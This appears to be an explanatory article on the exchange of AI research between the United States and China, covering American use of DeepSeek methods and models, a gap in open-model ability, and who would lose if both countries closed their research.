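American developers already use a lot of Chinese work. Ai2 used a DeepSeek algorithm for Olmo 3, and others build products on Chinese open models. When Laskai and Sacks warned that American companies would need access to Chinese research to keep up, they were thinking of fields such as computer vision and speech recognition, but their warning now applies to language models too.

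Raschka's figures give a rough idea of the value of the weights. In early December 2026, an American group limited to downloadable American models would have been about 84 days behind the best Chinese open model in ability. The group could still pay to use a better closed model, but it couldn't study that model's inner workings or retrain it as it liked.

Large American companies may gain even more from the papers. They can read DeepSeek's methods without publishing their own, and they have more chips to run DeepSeek's methods on, so a Chinese paper can be worth more to them than to the laboratory that wrote it.

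If the United States and China both closed their AI research, American universities would probably suffer most. They would lose the strongest models whose inner workings they can study, along with many of the training recipes they can check and improve. Companies in both countries would spend more time repeating each other's experiments, including the failed ones. Chinese laboratories would lose access to American university research, but they would lose little from American companies, which already publish few details of their best models.

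An American fence wouldn't automatically cut Americans off from published Chinese research. A paper posted in Hangzhou is readable in California whatever the US government does, and Chinese companies could stop publishing for commercial reasons even if the United States stayed completely open. The exchange of know-how is more fragile, because it needs visits, joint projects and some trust. If American universities shut out Chinese researchers, Americans could still download the next DeepSeek model, but they would have fewer people to ask about what the paper left out.
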